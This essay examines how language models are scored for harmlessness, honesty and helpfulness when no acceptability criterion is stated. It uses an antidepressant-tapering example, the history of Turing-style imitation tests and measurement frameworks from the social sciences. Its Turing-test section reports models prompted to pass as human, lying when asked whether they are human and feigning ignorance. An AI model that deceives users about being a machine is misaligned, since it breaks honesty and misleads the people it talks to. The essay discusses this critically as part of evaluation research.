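# Evaluating language models for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness without explicit acceptability criteria

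## What it means to score an output as harmless, honest or helpful

A large language model generates text in reply to a user's message. Developers, academics and outside auditors test these models by scoring their outputs, and many of the scores are named after qualities that people look for in one another, such as harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced this trio in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where they defined an "aligned" system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose the words for being simple and memorable, but also called them "subtle and ambiguous criteria".

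The target of an evaluation is the quality that evaluators claim to measure. An acceptability criterion is a stated rule for deciding which outputs pass. Many evaluations have a target but no criterion. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that, of 76 papers on provoking models into harmful output, 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition.

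### One answer, several verdicts

A woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking an antidepressant that makes her tired. The chatbot explains that people come off such drugs by lowering the dose gradually and suggests that she see her doctor. Is that answer harmless?

This is fairly ordinary medical advice. A reference answer in *OLAPH* (2024), which studies the accuracy of long medical answers, warns that stopping the antidepressant Lexapro suddenly can cause mood changes, headaches and tiredness. *Lived Experience Not Found* (2024), which compares models with experts on the side effects of psychiatric drugs, includes both very gradual tapering and talking to one's psychiatrist among its strategies. The difficulty is in deciding what "harmless" means.

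Suppose "harmless" means "free of dangerous content". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) comes close to this reading, listing dangerous advice, toxic content, privacy violations and manipulation as things a harmless output avoids. The tapering answer passes unless the rater (the person who judges outputs) thinks any talk of reducing a psychiatric drug is dangerous advice. An empty reply is more certain to pass. This matters in practice because evaluators have generally measured safety as refusal to answer harmful questions, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Some recent work also gives weight to whether a safe answer helps.

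Suppose instead that "harmless" means that this particular user comes to no harm. The output then can't be scored from the text alone, because the result depends on the drug, how long she has taken it, and whether she will see the doctor. Leaving out information can also hurt her. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) catalogues mistakes that include a discussion of antidepressants that didn't say which symptoms the patient should watch for, and it classes the resulting advice as dangerously incomplete. By that standard, the tapering answer fails if it lists no warning signs, and the empty reply is unlikely to pass.

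*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly this case. Its test set has 610 conversations touching on mental health, each with a rubric written by physicians (a list of criteria, often with points attached). In one conversation, the user has taken a pill for at least six months, thinks it may be clonazepam or citalopram, does not want to talk to a doctor, and demands a direct answer on whether it is safe to stop right now. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, returned an empty response in this conversation and nine others, and all ten responses scored near or below zero.

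An output could also be considered harmless if it breaches no written policy. The verdict then depends on the policy's wording. A tapering schedule would breach a policy against individual dosing advice, but not one that allowed general information plus a referral. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates models against written specifications of behaviour, gives an example of what such a text can contain, in which a user wants to know how depressed people hurt themselves and the "good" reply avoids discussing methods and offers support instead. A model could comply fully with a policy and still leave the woman worse off.

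"Honest" also has several definitions. Askell and colleagues ask for accuracy, calibration (a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time) and candour about the model's own abilities. The tapering answer could be factually accurate and still fail on calibration, if it sounded surer than the evidence allows, or on candour, if the model claimed to have treated patients. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which describes helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as "loosely defined", adds that an honest assistant does not feign mental states. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) prints the instructions for a judge model, a language model that does the rater's job. Those instructions reduce honesty to whether the response accurately reflects the user's request, so a false answer that kept closely to her question could pass.

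A rater who values directness might score the answer as less helpful because she asked a yes-or-no question and got an explanation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* counts an output as helpful when it addresses the user's underlying intent. Her intent may simply be to stop feeling tired, in which case suggesting a different drug would have helped her more than explaining how to quit this one. Askell and colleagues also say that the model should do the task as long as this is not harmful, so nobody can fully settle whether an answer is helpful without first settling whether it is harmless.

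### Vague, ambiguous, contested or just unexplained

Work on legal language distinguishes several ways a word can be unclear, and the same distinctions apply to evaluation targets such as "harmless". *Vagueness in law and language* (Waldron, 1994) gives a philosophical account of the problems with meaning that lawyers associate with the doctrine that a law can be void for vagueness. Durant's *Seeing sense* separates polysemy (one word with several meanings), vagueness and contestability in the general terms of law. An evaluation target can also be unclear because the evaluators never told the raters what to do.

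A word is vague when it has borderline cases, and *Vagueness in Law* (2000) uses the philosophy of language to explain the unclarity that arises in them. The word "gradually" in the tapering answer is vague. Lowering the dose over three months is gradual and lowering it over one day is not, but no exact number of days separates the two. "Harmless" is also vague, even after everyone has agreed that it means "no bad outcome for this user", because somebody still has to decide whether a headache that lasts one afternoon is a bad outcome.

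A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, even if each is precise. "Harmless" is ambiguous because it has the three readings above, and settling borderline cases such as headaches would not change that. "Safety" is ambiguous too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 AI benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring method), quotes developers' descriptions of what their benchmarks test. Under the general heading of safety, these descriptions include "safety refusal", "content safety" and a model's own ability to tell safe from unsafe.

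A target is contested when people understand the candidate meanings but disagree about which is right. One psychiatrist might hold that any answer that makes unsupervised quitting easier is harmful, while a patients' advocate might reply that withholding the information is the harm. Askell and colleagues accept that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and with who is using the assistant, when and where. Such disputes are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. They give harmlessness as an example of a contested definition.

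An evaluation procedure can lack instructions for applying a word, however clear or unclear the word itself is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of a loose definition, and so might disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Sometimes researchers omit the instructions deliberately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) said that their goal was not to define "helpful" and "harmless", and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit".

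A definition can resolve ambiguity by picking one sense of a word, which is why Bean and colleagues recommend stating one. It can also supply missing instructions, provided that it reaches the raters in a form they can apply to an actual answer. With vagueness, a definition mostly replaces the original problem with that of choosing a cutoff. Wallach and colleagues discuss how to measure whether a model reproduces pieces of its training data, and ask whether a piece should be 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) or 50. Any number would make the term precise, but the ordinary meaning of "piece" doesn't determine which number to use. Similarly, defining a "gradual" taper as one that lasts at least four weeks would make the word precise, but an answer that recommends 27 days would then fail.

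Defining a contested term does not end the dispute over what it means. If the evaluators define "harmless" as "free of dangerous content", the patients' advocate can still object that they did not measure harmlessness. The written definition helps her object more precisely, because she now knows exactly what they measured. Philosophers call a concept essentially contested when disputes of this kind are part of the concept itself.

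In debates about evaluation, people usually use "vague target" loosely to mean a target named by an everyday word when the evaluators have not fixed what that word covers. Any of the four defects may cause this, and often several do.

### The parts of an acceptability criterion

Before raters can apply the label "harmless", evaluators have to choose the quality to look at, the rule for judging it, the standard to compare it against, and the threshold at which a graded score becomes a pass or a fail.

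For the tapering answer, the quality might be the risk of withdrawal symptoms. The rule might be a rubric with one point for each of four items: the answer recommends lowering the dose gradually, warns against stopping abruptly, names symptoms that require help, and sends the user to a doctor. The standard of comparison might be what a competent pharmacist would say, and the four items would come from that. As described, the answer earns two points, for the gradual reduction and for the doctor, so it counts as harmless if the threshold is two points but not if it is three.

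People tend to overlook the standard an output is scored against. In the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, saw two responses at each step and picked the more harmful one. Their choices rank the two responses but set no threshold for an acceptable one. The data would look the same whether both responses were fine or both were terrible.

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic non-profit, is an example of scoring with explicit criteria. Its written standard sets out 12 categories of hazard, including health advice, and gives guidelines for classing a response as violating or non-violating (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). A group of specially trained models applies the standard, and people check a small share of the verdicts. The grading scheme, which includes a reference system, turns the results into one of five grades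 from Poor to Excellent. Readers can dispute any of these choices because they are stated. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

In practice, whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on the choice of judge. In *HealthBench-Psych*, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 when the marks of three judge models were averaged, and 0.483 when GPT-4.1 was the only judge. The benchmark has no pass mark, but if it had been set at 0.5, the model would have passed with the three judges and failed with GPT-4.1 alone.

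### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim drawn from a score. When the claim concerns an abstract quality such as harmlessness, the usual term is construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. Some reliability is easy to obtain with language models. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies ideas from survey economics, points out that evaluators can sample a model repeatedly, though they must then also check stability from one model version to the next.

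Agreement between raters does not show that their scores are valid. Suppose twenty women ask the antidepressant question, ten to each of two models. The first model refuses every time. The second explains tapering nine times and once tells the user to quit that night. Two raters who both take "harmless" to mean "free of dangerous content" could agree on all twenty answers. But a later follow-up finds that six of the women whom the first model refused had stopped abruptly on their own and gone through withdrawal.

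| | Model that refuses | Model that explains tapering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that both raters passed | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Users who avoided withdrawal | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The raters agreed on all twenty answers, so the score is as reliable as it could be, but it still puts the two models in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the women. The same score does support the claim that the refusing model gives fewer dangerous instructions. A score is therefore valid only for a particular claim. Reliability is still necessary, because if the raters had tossed coins, the score would support neither claim.

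Real evaluations show the same gap. The three judge models in *HealthBench-Psych* ranked 20 systems almost identically (rank correlations of 0.926 to 0.947, where 1 means the same order), but Flathers and colleagues write that nobody should take the scores as evidence that any model is safe or effective for mental-health support. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) reports that on R-Judge, a safety benchmark for AI agents, a perfectly consistent baseline that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the systems compared. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports growing caution in the field that high scores "are not self-interpreting".

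What would count as evidence, then? Wallach and colleagues go through several kinds, of which four come up constantly:

- Content validity: the tasks and the rubric cover the aspects of the target that matter, so a harmlessness test for medical answers would include missing warnings.
- Convergent validity: the score rises and falls with other measures of the same or a similar quality that have already proved sound, for instance careful ratings by pharmacists.
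- Discriminant validity: it does not simply track something else, such as politeness or length.
- Predictive validity: it forecasts events outside the test, in this case how many users go through withdrawal.

### The question and four answers to it

Can a score that bears the name of harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness be valid when nobody has stated what makes an output acceptable?

Some researchers, including Wallach and colleagues, who use a four-level framework from the social sciences, argue that evaluators must first write down what they mean by "harmless", "honest" or "helpful", because otherwise no one can tell what the score measures. Others argue that competent people recognise harm and help when they see them, so their judgements can serve as the measure without any definition. A third view is that evaluators discover their criteria only while judging real outputs, so it is futile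 to demand a complete list in advance. Still others argue that there is no single standard, because reasonable people judge the same answer by different standards, and that a single score hides their disagreement.

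## How generated language was judged, from Turing to chatbots

Researchers have judged machine-written text since the 1950s, usually without first defining the quality they were looking for. Many instead had judges compare the machine's text with a person's, or with the judges' own idea of what a person would write.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked whether machines can think. He rejected defining "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use, because the answer would then depend on something like a Gallup poll, and he replaced the question with a game.

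The game has three players, who type their messages so that their voices don't give them away. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked how long his hair is, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

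"As often as before" sets a pass mark without defining thinking. Applying it requires a first round with people, since nobody can know in advance how often the man will fool the interrogator. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. That was a forecast for around the year 2000, though people have often treated it as a threshold.

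Turing left only the quality under test undefined. He wrote that his question would not be quite definite until he had specified what "machine" meant, and he settled on digital computers.

A programmer who wants a machine to win Turing's game may have to make it get sums wrong. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about 30 seconds the answer is 105621, although the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he does observe that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give away a man who pretended to be a machine.

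### Natural sentences and faithful translations

In the 1960s linguists who followed Noam Chomsky distinguished grammatical sentences from acceptable ones. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it, and acceptable if speakers find it natural and easy to understand. "The doctor the nurse the patient called phoned left" is grammatical (the patient called the nurse, who phoned the doctor, who left), but hardly anyone accepts it on a first reading. Linguists can collect judgements of acceptability without giving speakers a criterion, because acceptability is defined by how sentences sound to speakers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to judging whether an answer about antidepressants is harmless, because that doesn't depend on how the answer sounds to raters.

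A translation can read naturally and still be wrong. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), treated naturalness and accuracy separately. ALPAC reviewed machine translation for its American government funders, and it paid for an experiment on six English translations of passages from a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*. People had produced three of the translations and machines the other three.

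Raters scored single sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale with a description at each point. A 9 meant that the sentence read like ordinary text, a 5 that the general idea was clear only after considerable study, and a 1 that the sentence was hopelessly unintelligible. The experimenters measured fidelity indirectly. Raters first took what meaning they could from the translated sentence, then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much it added. A high score meant that the translation had lost some of the meaning, and raters were to give the highest score if the original reversed what they had understood from the translation.

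Eighteen of the raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and eighteen were English speakers who read scientific Russian well. They knew that machines had made some of the translations, but not which ones. Each rater had an hour of instruction, including thirty practice sentences. They then rated 144 sentences over three ninety-minute sessions, timing themselves with stopwatches. The raters who knew no Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73.

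ALPAC called these assessments highly reliable, but the experiment had no pass mark. The closest thing to one was the description of point 6, where editing "could leave this in nearly acceptable form", and all three machine averages were below 6. Someone who only needed to know roughly what a Russian paper was about might still have been content with a 5, while a chemist about to repeat its procedure might have wanted better than an 8.

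Even the highest human score, given to a published translation presumably made with care, was 0.7 of a point below the maximum of 9. Without that score, a reader might have assumed that a competent translator reaches 9.

Scoring intelligibility and fidelity separately made very little difference, because the two averages were almost perfectly correlated. Translators who write clearly may also tend to be accurate. The procedure also encouraged the correlation, since a rater who could not understand a translated sentence was bound to find the original informative. Clear but false translations would have made the two scores diverge, but this happened for only a few sentences, so such translations seem to have been rare. Modern language models produce clear, false sentences quite easily, so the two scores might not agree for their output.

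In the early 1990s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran translation trials that used similar scores under new names. For adequacy, raters judged how much of the meaning of each piece of an expert translation appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, they scored each sentence from 1 to 5 on whether it was intuitively acceptable to a native speaker, well formed, grammatically correct and sensible in context. The linguists had carefully distinguished grammaticality from acceptability, but the fluency scale combined them in one number. A third score came from a reading test, in which people answered multiple-choice questions using only the translation. The trials ranked the competing systems rather than passing or failing them.

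### A paranoid patient, a doctor and a prize

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote a program, later known as PARRY, that imitated a paranoid patient in a typed interview. It classified each of the interviewer's remarks as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable for anger and a threat raised one for fear, and both contributed to a third variable for mistrust. The program then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences.

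In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) described validating a model as adding strength to its acceptability, and then asked, "But acceptability to whom and as what?" They answered that they meant acceptability to a small community of experts, as an imitation of how patients talk. They treated whether the program was an acceptable explanation of paranoia as a separate question. Few later evaluations of generated text have been as clear about who must find the text acceptable, and as what.

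They also thought Turing's game was a weak test. Womanliness seemed to them too vague to judge from typed text, and nobody had criteria for recognising a woman over a teletype. The game depended on how well an ordinary man could deceive. Turing also hadn't specified what the interrogator was told, which in their experience mattered a great deal. Judges who knew a computer might be involved stopped asking about the quality under study and started asking questions designed to catch a program.

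Colby and colleagues quote Robert Abelson's proposed fix to Turing's test. Judges first try to tell a human subject from a "foil", a person who differs from the subject in one quality, such as sex, age or skill. Suppose they succeed 70% of the time. The experimenter then replaces the subject with a program without telling the judges. If they still succeed about 70% of the time, the program passes for that quality. If the quality is sex and they succeed 90% of the time, the program is "too male", and at 55% it is not male enough. The pass mark comes from people, as Turing wanted, but the experimenter has to specify the quality first.

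In Colby's version of the test, psychiatrists typed questions to two "patients" in turn, a real one and the program, and rated how paranoid each was. They did not know that a computer was taking part. The program had a weak and a strong form, to test whether the ratings would reflect the difference. Colby and colleagues reported a satisfactory resemblance between the two groups of interviews. The comparison was slightly uneven because an assistant corrected typing errors in the questions sent to the program but not in those sent to the patients. It also included only four patients, one of whom took part four times.

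An earlier trial better shows what such judges can and cannot detect. Dozens of clinicians tried early versions of the program, and all but three judged it paranoid. The three diagnosed brain damage because the program often misunderstood what they typed and gave irrelevant replies. They correctly saw a problem with the patient's understanding but had no reason to suspect that the patient was a program. The other clinicians presumably took the same odd replies as signs of paranoia. Imitating a disturbed patient is therefore easier for a program than imitating a pharmacist.

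For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid*, Colby and Hilf (1972) then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, told them that one interview was with a computer model, and asked which. The transcripts came from eight other psychiatrists, who had each interviewed a patient and the program. Of the 41 judges who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf also sent the material to 100 members of a computing association, in case knowledge of programs helped more than knowledge of patients, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

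Both results are close to a coin toss, and Colby and Hilf concluded that experts could not tell the difference. With only 41 judges, though, the share of all psychiatrists who would get it right could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The judges also could not ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf accepted that the program would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

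A medical experiment published in 1979 used much the same design for text that didn't need to sound human. It tested MYCIN, another Stanford program, which recommended drugs for serious infections. Specialists judged whether each recommendation was acceptable without knowing whether it came from MYCIN or a human doctor. They approved MYCIN's recommendations at least as often as those of Stanford's own infectious-disease specialists.

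The MYCIN evaluation comes closer than PARRY's to what people want from a harmlessness score, although it did not test language. The specialists judged whether a patient should receive the treatment, so imitating a doctor's habits would not in itself have raised the program's score. The human recommendations served as a control on the judges. No prescriber satisfied every specialist in every case, so a score below 100% partly reflected disagreement among the specialists. If they had judged only MYCIN's recommendations, readers might have attributed the whole shortfall to the program.

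The Loebner Prize, a contest that began in 1991, again tested how well programs imitated people. Judges exchanged typed messages with hidden people and programs, and the most humanlike program won a medal even if it was not very humanlike. The first contest confined each conversation to one topic and discouraged trick questions. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected that this removed what made Turing's game hard, an interrogator who could ask anything. The winning program's author had entered it under the topic of whimsical conversation, where judges could take a non sequitur for wit. Twenty years earlier, Colby and colleagues had also noticed that when a human respondent joked and played games, ordinary judges could not tell him from a program with a limited grasp of language.

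### Raters without a reference

A generated story or chat reply has no original to check it against, as a translation does, and researchers in text generation mostly asked people to rate the text itself. Howcroft and others reviewed twenty years of this work in 2020 and found little agreement on terms. Researchers used the same term for different qualities and several terms for the same quality, often without defining them.

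Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, point out that evaluators often ask for an overall judgement of quality, naturalness or humanlikeness and leave the exact criteria to the rater. To test such judgements, they recruited 780 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and gave each five passages, some written by people and some by a language model, either GPT-2 or its larger successor GPT-3. The passages were stories, local news or recipes. With minimal instructions, participants rated each passage on a four-point scale from definitely human-written to definitely machine-generated, and explained their ratings.

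Raters correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a passage 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. In the GPT-3 groups, about two thirds of the answers were "human", although only half the passages were written by people. Agreement between raters was close to zero after correcting for chance. Even so, around half of the ratings were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

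Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the raters' explanations and found nearly twice as many remarks about form (spelling, grammar, style) as about content. Some raters took a spelling mistake as a sign that a machine had written the text, and one explained that AI usually has "terrible grammer" [sic]. Others took the same kind of mistake as a sign of a careless human writer.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on new groups of raters. One group read instructions about what to look for and what to ignore, another practised on examples with the answers explained, and a third compared human and machine passages written from the same opening. Accuracy rose to 55% at best. Only practice on examples improved accuracy significantly overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken alone.

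Near-zero agreement among raters would invalidate a rating of harmlessness, but in an imitation test it is close to what a pass looks like, because people who can't tell two sets of texts apart won't agree in their guesses. The same data can therefore be a success for the model and a failure for the raters as a measuring instrument. Clark and colleagues drew both conclusions, and recommended that researchers consider measuring how useful a text is to the people who will use it.

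### Three players again

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game in its standard modern form. An interrogator held two typed conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, knowing that exactly one of them was human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which one was the human. This is a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option even when both seem reasonable, though interrogators could also record how confident they were. The 284 participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

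The four programs were the language models GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen told each language model in its prompt that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer "persona" prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran a version with compulsory fifteen-minute conversations and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human.

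| Program | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A program passed if its share was not significantly below 50%. All the models in the table passed with the persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell from 73% to 36% over both groups, and LLaMa from 56% to 38%. The models were unchanged, so a paragraph about slang and shyness made the difference between a clear pass and a clear fail. Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the result, since every program needs some instructions, but they take it as a sign that the models cannot easily work out for themselves what will seem human to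 people. It is still hard to read the score as a property of GPT-4.5 alone.

Whether a program passes also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were Turing's 70%, a program would need to fool the interrogator in only 30% of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would then pass without a persona when both participant groups are combined, and ELIZA would fall less than three percentage points short among the Prolific participants.

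Jones and Bergen's rule makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of 76 games, which is not significantly below half, but the same rate over four times as many games would have been. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that it is hard to prove there is no difference, and they included ELIZA to check that interrogators were not just guessing. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators could spot a crude program, but not that the experiment would have detected a subtler one. This problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5's results with the persona, because interrogators picked it over the real person well over half the time.

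Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, deal with this by writing the margin into the definition. In their version a system B, which may be a machine, talks to something that is equally likely to be another copy of B or a system A with instructions to imitate B. If p is the probability that B guesses correctly, A passes when

p ≤ 1/2 + ε,

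where ε is the advantage over guessing that the experimenter is willing to overlook. The same rule can be carried over to the three-party game. Undergraduates picked the real person over LLaMa with the persona in about 54.6% of games, so if that were the true rate LLaMa would pass with ε at 0.05 and fail with ε at 0.04. Somebody has to choose.

The reasons interrogators gave most often concerned how the other party wrote, followed by how the conversation flowed, rather than the knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind. Some could only report a gut feeling. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Several took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that the human did not know something.

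Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a conversation fits the interrogator's ideas of people and machines. This explains how a program can be "more human" than a human. It also means that the standard will change as those ideas change. An interrogator in 1950 might have taken quick arithmetic as a sign of intelligence, but today it would suggest a computer.

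### Whether a comparison can replace a definition

All these tests are attractive because nobody has to define thinking, paranoia or good prescribing. The judges rely on their own understanding, and the comparison turns their judgments into a number. An imitation test supplies three of the four parts of an acceptability criterion: a rule for judging (say which one is the person), a standard of comparison (the person) and a threshold (chance, or some margin around it). It doesn't specify the fourth part, the quality to be judged, so judges use whatever they happen to notice, which in practice has meant typos, tone and slang.

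The things judges notice often conflict with honesty, one of the qualities evaluators care about. In 19% of the games that Jones and Bergen ran, the interrogator asked outright whether the other party was human, and a model that answered truthfully would lose. Jones and Bergen also remark that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting what it is. A model may also have to pretend not to know things, although Askell and colleagues ask for candour about its own abilities. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Passing it therefore shows, if anything, that a model can deceive people when told to.

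Turing never offered his game as a test of honesty, but a defender could adapt it by changing the person the machine is compared with. Raters could see two replies to the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant, one from a chatbot and one from a pharmacist. If they pick out the pharmacist only half the time, perhaps the chatbot's advice is as harmless as a pharmacist's, and nobody has had to define "harmless".

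This works only if raters would notice every difference that matters to her. Most people would not notice that one reply recommended reducing the dose twice as fast as it should have. Another pharmacist probably would, but the result would then depend on that pharmacist's knowledge of what does harm, and one might as well ask the pharmacist for that knowledge directly.

Differences that don't matter to her would count too. Tidy formatting could reveal the chatbot. It could also fail the test for being more careful, by listing more warning signs than a busy pharmacist would bother to type. Mitropolsky and colleagues construct an extreme case in which system B asks for a password that every copy of B knows. An imitator that has never interacted with B is detected at once, however well it matches B otherwise.

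The test also depends on the choice of pharmacist. An imitation of a careless pharmacist would pass as easily as an imitation of a good one, so whoever sets up the test needs some way to tell the two apart. Nobody would use a random stranger from the internet as the standard, because we already have a rough idea of whose advice is harmless. The comparison relies on this unstated idea.

The MYCIN experiment avoided the problem with imitation by asking specialists whether they accepted each recommendation. It included human prescriptions to show how strict the specialists were. Present-day voting between two chatbot replies does not require them to seem human either, but it sets no threshold for acceptability, and neither did the paired choices that Bai and colleagues collected. The results of both methods depend on what the judges understand by "acceptable" or "better", and on whether they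 are entitled to leave it unstated.

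## The view that definitions must come first

Researchers who think that judges may not leave "acceptable" unstated start from what people want scores for. A pharmacy chain that plans to put a chatbot on its website needs grounds for claiming that the chatbot is harmless, and it runs an evaluation to get them. From there the argument has four steps:

1. An evaluation supports a claim, such as "this chatbot is harmless".
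2. The content of that claim depends on what "harmless" means.
3. If nobody fixes the meaning, the designers of the test, the raters and the readers of the result each supply their own.
4. The score therefore supports no determinate claim about harmlessness.

Suppose raters pass 92 of the chatbot's 100 answers about antidepressants. The designers wrote questions that might provoke dangerous content. Some raters looked for that content, while others judged how the user would fare. The pharmacy takes the result to mean that few customers will come to harm. But nobody can tell from the score how often the chatbot produced dangerous content or how customers would fare, because the raters judged different things. A different mix of raters might have passed only 80 of the same answers.

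The score does show that these raters passed 92 of these answers, but few people would commission an evaluation to learn only that.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, give the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A test that counts calls to violence could measure the first well but miss a politely worded essay arguing that some group should lose the right to vote. Whether the test is a valid measure of hate speech therefore depends on which definition is used.

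### From a word to a number

Political scientists have long had the same trouble with "democracy". In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguished four levels, from such a word down to a set of scores, and Wallach and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Position*:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by the word.
- The systematised concept is the explicit definition that the evaluators choose, including what they will look for and how it adds up.
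- The measurement instruments are the tools that produce scores, such as instructions for raters, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the scores themselves.

Evaluators systematise the concept by choosing a meaning and spelling it out. They operationalise it by building the instruments, then apply them to a set of outputs. Finally, they interrogate the instruments and the scores by checking their validity, which may lead them to change the definition.

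Wallach and colleagues work through an example in which evaluators want to know how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". The evaluators narrow it by choosing particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also define demeaning text, for example as text that has dehumanising or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

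Many evaluations would stop at this definition, but Wallach and colleagues think it is still too broad because it doesn't connect the concept to anything a rater can observe. Their evaluators use research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics to list linguistic patterns found in demeaning text. The text may equate a group with an animal, an inanimate object, or a disease or disorder. It may also call for the group to be treated like an animal or give it the qualities of an object.

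Each pattern gets an indicator, a variable that holds the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. If x₁ to x₅ are the five counts, the extent of demeaning text in that output is

D = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

and the evaluators can add up D over all the outputs for a total. An output that twice compares women to animals and once compares older people to a disease scores 3. The concept is now fully systematised, although nobody has yet hired a rater or written any code.

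To operationalise it, the evaluators must decide who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists know how to identify them, members of the groups have experience that others lack, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training. The raters' guidelines define each pattern with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study shows where raters still disagree. In their 2024 paper, Wallach and colleagues instead suggested a classifier that marks each pattern as present or absent. Human raters would give a score of 5 to an output that compares women to animals five times, while the classifier would mark the pattern only once, even though both methods cover the same patterns.

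Evaluators also have to specify which conversations their result covers, because a chatbot might never demean people who ask it for recipes but constantly demean people who try to provoke it.

Because the evaluators wrote the definition down, others can identify exactly what it misses. A colleague might point out that the patterns don't cover common slurs. People with disabilities might add that the evaluators have overlooked text that calls them "inspirational".

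Wallach and colleagues think much of the benefit of a written definition is that people can debate whether the evaluators chose the right meaning separately from whether they measured it. Someone who can't read a classifier's code can still argue about the meaning of "demeaning". Without a written definition, she would have to work out the evaluators' choices from the code and the instructions to raters.

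### The antidepressant question again

The pharmacy can go through the same steps. Its background concept of harm includes dangerous content, bad outcomes for the user, breaches of policy, and the withholding of information, which the patients' advocate says is itself a harm. The pharmacy cares about its customers' health, so it decides that an answer is harmful to the extent that it makes avoidable withdrawal symptoms more likely, compared with what a pharmacist would have said at the counter.

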